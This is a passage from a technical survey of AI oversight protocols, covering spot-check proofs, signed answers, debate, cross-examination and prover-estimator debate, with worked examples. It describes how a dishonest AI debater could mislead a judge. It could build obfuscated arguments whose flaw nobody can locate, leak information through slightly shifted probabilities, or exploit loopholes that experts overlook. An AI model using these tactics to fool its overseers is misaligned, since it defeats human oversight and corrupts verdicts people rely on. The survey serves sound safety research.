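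Another reason not to treat the heuristic as a law is that the impossibility proofs apply to protocols that must work even if the answers have no pattern, whereas people's judgements do have patterns. Debate between two provers relativizes, but it needs an honest and capable opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen et al., July 2026) examines what a single prover can do if the judgements, or the way a procedure combines them, have useful structure.

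### When every answer matters

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves an impossibility result for fast provers. It studies computations of t steps that can query a random oracle (ROM stands for "random oracle model"). For some of these computations, the verifier must make a number of queries proportional to t, about as many as it would need to do the computation itself. This holds even if the protocol is interactive and only has to withstand cheating provers with limited computing power.

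Suppose a cheating prover claims that an expert would approve an odd number of 10,000 given cases, when the number is even. The prover picks one case at random and runs the honest prover's program with the wrong answer for that case. This makes the count odd, so the program produces a valid proof. All the other answers are genuine, so the verifier can discover the lie only by asking the expert about that case.

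Suppose a claim depends on an expert's answers to 10,000 questions, and a cheating prover changes one answer to make a false claim look true. If the verifier asks the expert 1,000 of the questions, it asks the changed one 10% of the time. An honest prover with a true claim succeeds with probability at least 2/3, so the cheating prover succeeds with probability at least 2/3 − 1/10, or about 57%. To reduce this to 1/3, the verifier has to ask at least a third of the questions on average. Cheating takes no more computation than honest proving, so cryptography doesn't prevent it. For example, Kilian's protocol can establish that a procedure reaches a certain verdict from a given list of answers, but not that the answers came from the expert.

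### Spot checks for robust procedures

The parity of 10,000 answers is an extreme case, because changing any one answer changes the result. Chen and colleagues call a procedure ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the answers never changes its output. If later questions depend on earlier answers, a changed answer can also lead to different questions, and the output must still stay the same.

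Suppose a procedure puts 10,000 questions about a long contract to an expert and turns the answers into a verdict. With ε = 1%, the verdict survives up to 100 wrong answers. The simplest protocol works as follows:

1. The verifier picks a collision-resistant hash function.
2. The prover runs the procedure, lists all 10,000 questions with their answers, hashes the list in a tree and sends the final hash value.
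3. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows a list with this hash value from which the procedure asks exactly the listed questions and reaches the claimed verdict.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε = 200 random positions. The prover reveals the entries there, and the verifier puts those questions to the expert and rejects if any answer differs.

Step 3 is an ordinary computation, because the list already contains the answers. Step 4 tests whether those answers match the expert's. If more than 100 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, all 200 checks miss them with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If at most 100 are wrong, robustness guarantees that the verdict is correct. So the chance of accepting a false verdict is at most about 13%, unless the prover breaks the cryptography. With 1,375 checks, that bound drops below one in a million. If each judgement takes a minute, the expert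 would need about 167 hours for all 10,000 questions, about 23 hours for 1,375, and 3 hours and 20 minutes for 200.

Chen and colleagues give four protocols, the first two with error probability 2^−σ. In the table, D is the depth of the procedure's circuit, and d is the number of levels of questions, where questions at each level may depend on answers from earlier levels. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors, except in the last protocol's question count, which is exactly one.

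| Assumption | Cheating prover | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | Unlimited | σ/ε | D |
| Robust, d levels of questions | Unlimited | σd/ε | dD |
| Robust, any number of levels | Polynomial time | 1/ε | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial time | 1 | log n |

The first two use GKR and proofs of proximity instead of cryptography, and the second also needs checksums for each level. The total length of their messages grows with the number of wrong answers the procedure tolerates, so making it more robust reduces the number of questions but eventually lengthens the conversations.

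The robust protocols all save the expert's time only if the prover can get the answers elsewhere. In the model, the honest prover asks the oracle every question. If the oracle is a single expert, that expert has to answer all 10,000 questions before the 200 checks begin.

A trained model could predict the answers instead, but the protocol only works if the predictions are very accurate. Suppose the model is right 99.5% of the time. It makes about 50 mistakes, which is within the tolerance, so its verdict is correct. Yet it passes all 200 checks only about 37% of the time. The verifier can't fix this by allowing a mistake or two, because a sample of 200 contains on average one mistake at an error rate of 0.5% and two at 1%. It would need a much larger sample to tell these rates apart. An honest prover has the same problem when an expert sometimes answers the same question differently.

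### Which verdicts are robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement because people make mistakes, so a verdict that depends on a few answers wouldn't mean much. This is a good reason to want robust procedures, but it doesn't show that the procedures people use are robust. In their opening example, a contract is acceptable only if every passage is correct, so a single changed answer can reverse the verdict.

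The operator's alternating claim has the same problem, because a single attack that no patch stops makes it false. If some attack has only one working patch, changing the expert's answer about one follow-up turns a true claim into a false one. Exhaustive search over 2⁶⁰ judgements is therefore not robust in general, even against a single wrong answer.

Chen and her co-authors suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This makes individual answers more reliable, but it doesn't make the procedure tolerate a larger fraction of wrong answers. Suppose 101 people judge each of the contract's 10,000 passages. A cheating prover only has to falsify 51 of the 1,010,000 answers, all about one bad passage. The procedure tolerates 50 wrong answers, so ε is about 0.005%, and the verifier has to make 40,400 checks, four times as many as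 asking one expert about every passage. Redundancy would have to spread the influence of each passage over a large share of the questions. Chen and her co-authors leave open how to do this in general and which realistic tasks are robust.

False answers do less damage to verdicts based on counts. One example is the claim that the expert finds at least half of 10,000 sentences clear. This claim isn't strictly robust either, because if the true number is 4,950, a prover can reach the threshold with 50 false answers. But a verifier that accepts after 200 checks can still conclude, with an error probability of about 13%, that at least 4,900 sentences are clear. Without a prover, the verifier would need a random sample of several thousand sentences to tell 50% from 49% with similar reliability.

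Procedures in which early answers determine later questions are often fragile. If the first question is which country's law governs the contract, a wrong answer can lead to thousands of questions about the wrong law. Even if the expert answers all of them correctly, the verdict can still be wrong.

Robustness also gives no protection against systematic error, because this model counts whatever answer the oracle gives as correct. If the expert always overlooks a certain kind of loophole, the honest prover's list contains the same oversights, and every spot check confirms them. Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. If five people each err on 10% of questions independently, their majority is wrong on about 0.9%, but if all five err on the same 10%, the majority is wrong on 1,000 of the 10,000 questions, ten times the tolerance in the example. An AI system that writes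 the contract could also learn which loopholes people miss. The protocol establishes only what the experts would conclude if they answered every question.

The verifier also needs a description of the procedure that turns the answers into a verdict, so it has nothing to check if nobody yet knows how to break the task down into questions.

### Oracles that answer at field points

The last protocol in the table assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial and that anyone may query it at any field point. It makes no assumption about the procedure.

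The prover encodes its list of questions as a polynomial G, with G(1) the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. The polynomial F(t) = O(G(t)), where O is the oracle, gives the answers in the same order. The prover commits to both polynomials with short cryptographic values that it can't change later, and proves that the procedure reaches the claimed verdict from these questions and answers. The verifier picks a random point u, has the prover reveal G(u) and F(u), and queries the oracle once to check that O(G(u)) equals F(u).

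For example, let the oracle square its input modulo 101, and let the questions be 3 and 7, so that the answers are 9 and 49. Then G(t) = 4t − 1 and F(t) = 16t² − 8t + 1. A prover that falsely claims the second answer is 50 can commit to 16t² − 7t, which equals 9 at t = 1 and 50 at t = 2. If the verifier draws u = 10, then G(10) = 39, and the false polynomial gives 15. The oracle's answer to question 39 is 6, so the verifier rejects. The false polynomial agrees with the correct one only at t = 1. With 10,000 questions and an oracle of degree 100, two different polynomials agree on at most a million points, so in a field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements a false polynomial passes the check with probability below one in two trillion.

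Question 39 was not one of the two the procedure asked, and a human expert probably wouldn't recognize it as a question at all. Any set of yes-or-no answers to n-bit questions extends to a polynomial of degree at most n, so the low-degree requirement is easy to meet, but it is hard to get someone to evaluate that polynomial.

Aaronson and Wigderson's *Algebrization* makes this requirement precise by modifying the definition of relativization so that whoever carries out a simulation can query a low-degree extension of the oracle as well as the oracle itself. The paper shows that all known results based on arithmetization, including IP = PSPACE, hold under the modified definition. With such an extension, the verifier can finish a sumcheck by querying it at a random field point. Shamir's proof fails for human judgement because people can supply the oracle but not its extension.

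A database can have a low-degree extension, but a trusted party has to go through all the data to compute the extension's value at a random point. Chen and colleagues give the web as an example of such a database. They also hope to extend the approach to oracles that a simple machine learning model can imitate. If such a model scores contracts by a low-degree formula, the verifier can evaluate the formula at any point. The proof is then about the model's scores and doesn't show whether they match human judgement.

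### Signed answers

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) avoids both assumptions by having the oracle sign its answers. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a public key. The prover collects a signature on each question and answer. It then uses a protocol like Kilian's to prove that it holds a list of validly signed questions and answers from which the procedure reaches the claimed verdict. The verifier doesn't have to ask the oracle anything, and the procedure can be one where changing a single answer can change the verdict, such as "every passage is correct".

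But the expert now has to answer every question and sign each answer, so the method saves the verifier's time but not the expert's. It is most useful when many verifiers rely on the same judgements, or when the signer is a laboratory or a database. The signer must keep the key secret and sign only genuine answers, and the AI system must be unable to forge signatures.

Signatures also make it possible to keep data confidential. Suppose a company claims to have a molecule that passes a series of laboratory tests, but doesn't want to reveal its structure. A cheating prover could pick an arbitrary molecule and run the honest prover's program as if that molecule had passed every test. To catch it, the verifier has to request a test of that molecule, which it can do only if it knows the structure. Any sound protocol without signatures must therefore let the verifier learn the structure from an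 honest prover too. Chiesa and colleagues use this argument to prove that, with a random oracle, some claims have no protocol that keeps the prover's data secret, even if the verifier can run for longer than the computation itself. Adding an opposing prover doesn't help, because the verifier could play the opponent's part itself.

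## Debate between two provers

With a single prover, the verifier had to evaluate φ at field points, where no expert can judge its value. A debate avoids this by using two provers, a defender who argues that a claim is true and a challenger who argues that it is false. For an alternating claim, the defender chooses a value for each existentially quantified variable, the challenger chooses one for each universally quantified variable, and the verifier judges only the case they arrive at.

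### One move for each quantifier

In the running example, the challenger picks an attack x, the defender answers with a patch y, and the challenger picks a follow-up z. The verifier evaluates φ(x, y, z) once and rules for the defender if the result is 1. If the operator's claim is true, the defender can answer every attack with a patch that holds against every follow-up. If it is false, the challenger can open with an attack that leaves every possible patch open to some follow-up.

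The debate takes three 20-bit messages, whereas Shen's protocol takes 1,890 rounds and up to 118 kilobytes. The debate needs no coin tosses, and the verdict is always right if both sides play perfectly. The verifier evaluates φ only on one real attack, patch and follow-up, so an expert can supply the answer by judging one case instead of 2⁶⁰.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to play such games before a human judge. They proved that debates with polynomially many moves can decide every problem in PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly. Their proof translates any instance of a PSPACE problem into a quantified formula. The defender sets the "there exists" variables and the challenger sets the "for every" variables, in the order of the quantifiers, and the verifier evaluates the formula on the resulting assignment. The defender can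 therefore force a win exactly when the formula is true. Conversely, a program with polynomial memory can search through all possible games, so these debates cannot decide any problem outside PSPACE.

Irving and his co-authors state the theorem without an oracle, but Chen and colleagues note in their work on avoiding debate that it relativizes. The innermost part of the translated formula says that a program gets from one configuration to another in a single step. If the program can query an oracle, the only change to the proof is that this step can include at most one query, which the verifier makes.

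### What the honest debater has to find

The verifier now does very little work, but the debaters must find winning moves. A defender facing a particular attack may have to test every patch against every follow-up, which takes up to 2⁴⁰ evaluations of φ. Deciding the whole claim would take more, because it would also mean considering the other million attacks. A defender with a short recipe for choosing patches only has to apply it, whereas a sumcheck prover with the same recipe still has to compute exponentially long sums.

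The challenger has a harder job than the defender. To refute a false claim, it must find an attack that no patch stops, which can take the full 36 years of an exhaustive search. If the strings are 100 bits long, the defender's search grows to 2²⁰⁰ evaluations and the challenger's to 2³⁰⁰, so neither can play perfectly unless φ has structure that makes the search easier.

Suppose exactly one attack has no patch. A cheating defender can make the false claim without computing anything, and a challenger that picks an attack at random exposes it about once in a million debates. Soundness in an interactive proof with one prover depends only on the verifier's coins, but in a debate it also depends on the challenger's skill. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they regard whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical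 question. In this example, refuting the lie may take decades, so it is harder than telling it.

Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. When the pixels were random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater first committed to different digits and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Each debater simulated 10,000 continuations before every move and had full access to the judge, so the experiment provides little evidence about debaters that can't search their game this thoroughly. Irving and colleagues do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

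### Halving a disputed computation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debaters to polynomial time. In a doubly efficient debate, an honest debater who defends a true claim or challenges a false one must win against every opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. The verifier must run in far less time than the debaters and make few oracle queries.

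Their first protocol is for a program that runs for T steps with S bits of memory. The defender claims that the program gets from its starting configuration to a certain final one. They then proceed by bisection:

1. The defender states the configuration halfway through the disputed stretch.
2. The challenger says which half is wrong.
3. The debaters repeat this on the chosen half until a single step remains.
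4. The verifier checks that step, asking the oracle if the step includes a question.

For example, suppose the program starts with 3 and squares its number modulo 101 eight times. The correct sequence is 3, 9, 81, 97, 16, 54, 88, 68, 79, but the defender claims the result is 80. It states 16 for step 4, which is correct, so the challenger disputes the second half. It then states 20 for step 6, which is wrong, so the challenger disputes the stretch from step 4 to step 6. The defender states 54 for step 5, which is correct, so the remaining claim is that squaring 54 gives 20. The verifier computes 54² = 2,916, which is 88 modulo 101, and rules for the challenger.

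If a claim about a stretch of the computation is false, the claim about at least one of its halves is also false, and an honest challenger finds that half by running the program. If the claim is true and the defender states the correct configurations, the claims about both halves are true in every round, so the challenger gains nothing by choosing either.

Halving with one prover is weak because the verifier has to pick a half at random. With two provers, the challenger picks the half, which removes this weakness. For the scrambling program with 2⁴⁰ steps, the defender sends 40 configurations and the challenger replies with 40 bits, while the single-prover protocol of 2026 would need billions of configurations.

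In general, the honest debaters run in time O(T log T), which is little more than it takes to run the program. The log T factor is the overhead of simulating each step. The verifier reads about log T configurations, makes a constant number of oracle queries, and runs in time O(S log T).

Irving and colleagues had already described this kind of halving, in a debate about how many prime numbers lie below 2ⁿ. The defender states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, the challenger points to the half with the wrong count, and after n rounds the verifier tests one number for primality. The debaters may count by any method, and Irving and colleagues cite an algorithm that takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about a billion for n = 60. A sumcheck prover could not use such a shortcut directly, because it would have to answer questions about field points as well as counts.

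### Pointing to a single mistake

Bisection gives the verifier a lot to read if the program uses a lot of memory. With a megabyte of memory and 2⁴⁰ steps, the defender sends 40 megabytes, all of which the verifier must read. Cross-examination avoids this. It lets the verifier read selected parts of the debate, and it lets the debaters and the verifier question independent copies of either debater. Each copy can't see what the others were asked. If the debater is a language model, removing earlier messages from its context creates such a copy.

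The protocol for a program with T steps is simpler than bisection. The defender writes a record of the whole computation, with one bit per step. The challenger names a step it says is wrong and the earlier entries that step depends on. The verifier reads those entries and checks the step. For 2⁴⁰ steps, the record takes up about 137 gigabytes, but the verifier reads only a few entries. The verifier makes a constant number of oracle queries and, if each query has l bits, runs in time O(l log T), however much memory the program uses. The debaters still need O(T log T) time.

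Suppose a verdict on a contract depends on an expert's answers to 10,000 questions. The defender lists all the answers, the challenger disputes one, and the expert answers that question. Unlike the spot checks with a single prover, this works even if changing any one answer would reverse the verdict, because an honest challenger tells the verifier which answer is false.

For this to work, the challenger has to know the expert's answers. Suppose it predicts 10,000 answers with 99.5% accuracy and the defender falsifies one. The challenger then disagrees with about 51 answers, 50 of them because of its own mistakes, and if it can dispute only one, it picks the false one about 2% of the time. An honest defender with the same accuracy would give about 50 wrong answers and would lose to a challenger that knew the right ones. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors leave open whether approximate knowledge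 of the oracle can be enough for the debaters.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced cross-examination in 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that when the debaters are computationally unbounded, it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have certificates of exponential length that a program can check in exponential time. Separate copies of the defender answer questions about the certificate, so nobody has to write it down. The copies contradict each other unless they all describe the same certificate.

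In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) use competing provers to choose between two prediction models, such as models of how proteins interact, when checking a single prediction takes an expensive experiment. Both provers report the experimental results to the verifier. If they disagree about any result, the verifier runs one of the disputed experiments itself and from then on believes the prover that was right. When every wrong prediction counts equally and all inputs are equally likely, the verifier can pick a model whose error rate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the better one's, for any ε > 0, after a single experiment. With one prover, it would have to check almost every possible input to do as well. But the honest provers may need exponential time, and Canetti and colleagues show that this is unavoidable in general, because fast provers would make it possible to solve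 problems such as satisfiability quickly.

### When the same question gets different answers

Experts don't always answer the same question in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this with a stochastic oracle, which answers yes to each question with a fixed probability, independently each time. A single answer then can't show that the defender lied, so the defender states probabilities. In each of the T rounds:

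1. The defender states the probability that the next bit of the record is 1.
2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from an independent copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum.
3. The bit is 1 if the result is at most the stated probability, and 0 otherwise.
4. The challenger may stop the debate and dispute the stated probability.

If the defender could choose the random number alone, it could state the correct probability and still pick whichever bit it preferred. With two independent numbers, the result is uniformly random as long as one of them is. If the challenger disputes a probability, the verifier estimates it by sampling the oracle's answers, and the defender wins if its figure is close enough to the estimate. For example, in a review of studies on caffeine, the defender might say that three quarters of raters would find a serious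 flaw in a certain study. If the challenger disputes this, the verifier asks raters only about that study.

Small errors can add up over many rounds, so the theorem requires a Lipschitz condition. A program is K-Lipschitz if changing each of the oracle's probabilities by at most δ changes the program's probability of accepting by less than Kδ. The honest debaters then need time O(K²T log T), and the verifier needs time O(K² + l log T) and O(K²) oracle queries. The verifier accepts true claims with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the protocol widens the gap.

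The condition rules out many of the same procedures as robustness for a single prover. If a majority of 10,000 answers decides the verdict and each answer is yes with probability 90%, then K is at most 2.5, because the probabilities would have to fall by about 0.4 to change the majority. If every passage of a contract must be correct and the expert approves each with certainty, K is about 10,000, and K² far exceeds the number of questions. Every program that runs for T steps meets the condition with K proportional to T, but the verifier saves work only if K grows more slowly than √T.

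Even with K = 1, the verifier in the published protocol must estimate the disputed probability to within 1/600, and it draws about 20 million answers to do this. This number is a constant in the theorem because it doesn't grow with T, but no panel of experts could supply so many answers.

The tolerance for small errors also lets the defender influence what the verifier learns beyond the verdict, even though the verdict is still correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the defender can shift its stated probabilities slightly to tell the verifier something about an unrelated question, and still win. Each round reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and his co-authors propose checking for consistent deviations over several rounds, which reduces how much the defender can reveal this way but doesn't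 eliminate it.

### What polynomial-time debaters can decide

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover claims that some solution exists. The defender first proposes a witness w, such as a plan with a step-by-step justification, and the debaters then argue about a polynomial-time procedure for checking w. The time bounds assume that the honest defender already has a valid witness, so they exclude the time needed to find it. The honest challenger doesn't need a witness, because if the claim is false, every witness fails the check, and the challenger can run the check to find a mistake in the defender's record.

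The main limit of these protocols is that they apply only to work that people could check in full, given enough time. The debaters must be able to produce a record of polynomial length that people could confirm step by step through careful analysis. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a very capable AI system might solve a problem in polynomial time even when no such record exists.

The debaters also have to go through all of this record. If every claim in an argument rests on q smaller claims, and those on q others, for d levels, the argument ends in q^d basic claims. Doubly efficient debate lets the judge check just one of them, but the debaters still need O(q^d) time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers this infeasible in most cases. If q is 10, six levels give a million basic claims and twelve give a trillion.

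Polynomial-time debaters almost certainly can't decide all of PSPACE either, because the simulation argument that limits a single polynomial-time prover also applies to debates. One program can run the verifier and both debaters' honest strategies, and the debater who is right will win. A doubly efficient debate for TQBF would therefore put all of PSPACE in BPP, or in MA if the defender also needs a witness.

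If φ is a black box, the program that plays all three parts also has to ask the oracle the debaters' questions, which for the contract means all 10,000 of them. The second prover therefore saves verifier time and expert judgements, but it doesn't let fast debaters solve harder problems.

When the operator's claim involves long strings, neither debater is likely to find perfect moves in polynomial time. A debater may then win by searching better than the opponent, or by making an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw the opponent can't find.

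### How much of a debate the verifier has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues counted how many bits of the input and the debate the verifier has to read. They call the smallest number that always allows a correct verdict the debate query complexity.

The method is to hold a second debate about the verifier's own calculation. Suppose the verifier would use a circuit with m gates to judge the debate. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The verifier reads the number of that gate, which has about log₂ m bits, and then three more bits for the gate's value and its two inputs. If φ in the operator's claim is a circuit with 10,000 gates, the verifier reads 14 + 3 = 17 bits, without reading the attack, the patch and the follow-up in full.

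A debate for a PSPACE problem has a verifier of polynomial size, so log m is O(log n) for inputs of n bits. The theorem states that the functions with debate query complexity O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-length advice string for each input length. Every function with this query complexity is in PSPACE/poly because a verifier that reads only O(log n) bits can reach only polynomially many positions across all possible runs. The debaters can omit the rest of the debate, and the advice can list what the verifier does in each case.

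The same counting shows that the verifier must read at least log n bits if the answer depends on every input bit, because a verifier that reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions. A randomized verifier with an error of at most 1/3 must still read at least log n − 3 bits.

*Debate is efficient with your time* gives about 20 bits as the amount to read for an input of a million bits, regardless of how hard the problem is. That figure is log n, where n is the input length, but the construction needs log m + 3, where m is the number of gates in the verifier's circuit. This is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion, so the number is tiny but depends on the circuit. The count also assumes that the verifier's calculation is a circuit. How it changes when the verifier must consult a human judge is an open question.

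The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computation. This doesn't matter for functions with small circuits, because the honest debaters only have to evaluate the circuit. For harder problems in PSPACE, they must also find the winning moves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a verifier has to read when the debaters' computation is limited.

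## Arguments too costly to refute

Doubly efficient debate requires a full record of the argument in steps that people can judge, and that record may be far too long to write. In a recursive debate, the defender splits a claim into a few parts, the challenger disputes one of them, the defender splits that part further, and so on, so the debaters work out only one path through the argument instead of writing all of it. But a dishonest defender can make an obfuscated argument, in which a false claim is split so that both debaters know some part must be false but neither can tell which.

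### A flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. A program can show that a number isn't prime without finding a factor. For example, for every odd prime p, 2^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. Since 2⁹⁰ leaves remainder 64 when divided by 91, 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. Both debaters can run such a test on RSA-2048, but no published method can factor it in a feasible time.

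In a simplified version of their example, the defender claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It only has to rule out factors up to the square root, so it picks a number X in this range and makes two claims, that there is no factor below X and that there is none from X upwards. It chooses X so that the factor seems equally likely to be on either side. The challenger knows that one claim is false. If it could reliably tell which, it could find the factor by repeating the choice on smaller and smaller ranges, which would be a fast method for factoring. Without such a method, it has to guess. After 20 rounds, the chance that the remaining range still contains the factor is below one in a million, and it takes about a thousand rounds to reach a single number that a judge can test by division.

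Having as much computing power as the defender doesn't help the challenger, because the defender doesn't know where the flaw is either and doesn't need to. The defender only has to split the range, which takes almost no work, while the challenger has to factor the number to find the flaw.

The judge can't side with a debater merely for saying that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a liar can say the same about an honest argument. If an honest debater presented a correctness proof for the primality test, the liar could insist that one of its lemmas is wrong. Checking individual steps is unlikely to help the judge tell the two arguments apart, since every step in the honest argument and almost every step in the obfuscated one is correct. Barnes and Christiano think that an honest debater could still win this debate by explaining that mistakes in the proof would be much easier to find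 than factors. With other obfuscated arguments, the honest debater has no such difference to point to.

One of their constructions uses only logic. To defend a false claim F, the defender picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues for "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The defender then picks another such statement B, splits "A" into "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A", and splits "A implies F" in the same way. Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 levels, only one of the 1,048,576 claims is false. The defender can write these claims without knowing whether A or B is true.

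Barnes and Christiano found the problem in experiments where people debated physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. Each judge had got at least one easy physics problem wrong in a screening test. As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. Honest arguments also became long, and two had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument worked out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a basic claim to favour the honest side.

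Expertise may not help someone find the flaw in an argument. A physicist can know the answer from solving many similar problems, but an argument that a layperson can follow may use steps that the physicist never thinks about. Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust a large argument only if a random search would find a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make the conclusion false.

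### What people and machines can't judge

Arguments that take too much work to refute cannot arise as a problem in a model with a single oracle for human judgement that the debaters can predict perfectly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) therefore adds a second oracle for the debaters' own judgement, such as heuristics that a model has learned in training. Each oracle can answer yes, no or "I don't know". The debaters' oracle knows everything that the human oracle knows and possibly more. A program can break any question that the debaters' oracle answers into steps that people can judge, but the amount of work this takes depends on the question.

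For example, suppose a program asks the debaters' oracle 10,000 questions, and each answer takes 10,000 steps to explain to a person. Explaining every answer would take 100 million steps. In a recursive debate, the defender lists the 10,000 answers, the challenger disputes one, and the defender writes out the 10,000 steps behind it. The transcript has only 20,000 steps, so a person can judge debates about questions that no person could answer directly.

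But this works only if the debaters' oracle can answer the questions. If it returns "I don't know" for all 10,000, the defender can make up answers with just one wrong, and the challenger can't tell which to dispute. Questions about whether RSA-2048 has a factor in a certain range are of this type.

Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting the challenger test the defender with a question of its own. For example, the challenger could multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of the defender whether the product has a factor in some range. If the copy can't answer, the defender's other answers are probably made up. The challenger must create a realistic question and its answer, which isn't always feasible. In a proof-of-work puzzle, for instance, the solver must extend a random text so that its hash value has a prescribed form, and even one solved example is hard to produce.

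### Answering with probabilities

A debater who can't locate a flaw can still say how likely each part is to contain it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, base a protocol on this idea. Alice, the prover, answers the original question, splits her claim into q parts and chooses which part to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities. Each round goes as follows:

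1. Alice says whether Bob's current probability for the claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
2. Bob gives a joint probability distribution for the answers to the parts.
3. If the new distribution implies a different probability for the claim than Bob stated before, Alice wins an amount proportional to the difference if she named its direction correctly, and loses that amount if she named the wrong one.
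4. Alice picks a part, and the debate continues with Bob's probability for it.

In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new distribution. Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which depends on how well Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

If Alice splits a false claim into ten parts and nobody knows which one is false, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be. He is then certain that the claim is false, yet he gives each part a 90% probability of being true. If Alice picks a part for human judgement and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, so on average she gains nothing. She would profit on average only if she knew better than Bob where the flaw is.

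A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true claim. If all ten parts are true, he can say that exactly one is false. This rejects the claim outright, although his probability for each part is off by only ten percentage points. To limit how much such small errors can affect the combined answer, the protocol requires a stable decomposition. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors depend on each other. A decomposition into ten parts that must all be true has ρ = 10. The 2025 preprint defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. A July 2026 version corrects the error by using the definition given here.

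The stakes grow by a factor of ρ from each level to the next, so that exposing Bob late in the debate makes up for Alice's earlier losses. For a debate with d levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every part correctly and her decomposition is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's, some Bob limits her average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small amount η.

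Lying therefore lowers Alice's average reward over many questions, but the payoff in a single debate is an imperfect sign of who is right. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob for several steps for every step Alice trains.

Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses even if her claim is true, because the protocol can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) accept this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant is safe. They describe the result as no answer rather than a false one, but the protocol is less useful if many relevant questions have only unstable arguments.

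Bob also needs more computation than Alice. The theorem gives him a circuit of size

O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²)

for inputs of n bits, and each gate may run Alice's strategy. The factor 2^(3q) arises because Bob's distribution covers all 2^q combinations of answers. For q = 5, ρ = 2, d = 3 and n = 1,000, guaranteeing that Alice answers at least 95% of questions correctly requires η = 1/1,600. The formula then gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ gates, ignoring constants. The full argument has only 5³ = 125 basic claims, so it would be far easier to check them all. Any savings come with much larger arguments.

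The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find Bob's circuit. It starts by giving all combinations equal probability. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the correct answers, the proof adjusts the probabilities to defeat that test. It needs few enough adjustments to keep the circuit small, but each one requires the correct answers, which take exponential computation to obtain. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considers the exponential-time algorithm likely necessary in general, and asks for either a proof of this or natural assumptions under which a fast algorithm would work.

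### Sampling a part to check

The protocol of Li and colleagues keeps the stability requirement but doesn't require Bob to give probabilities. Alice splits her claim into parts and states an answer for each, and these answers must imply the claim. Bob can then try to show that the decomposition is too sensitive to wrong answers. If he succeeds, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a part at random for the next level. After d levels, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it is correct.

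For example, Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support a statistical assumption, and names 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false claim, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If Alice names only 50 papers, a single false claim can decide the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so he objects to the decomposition instead.

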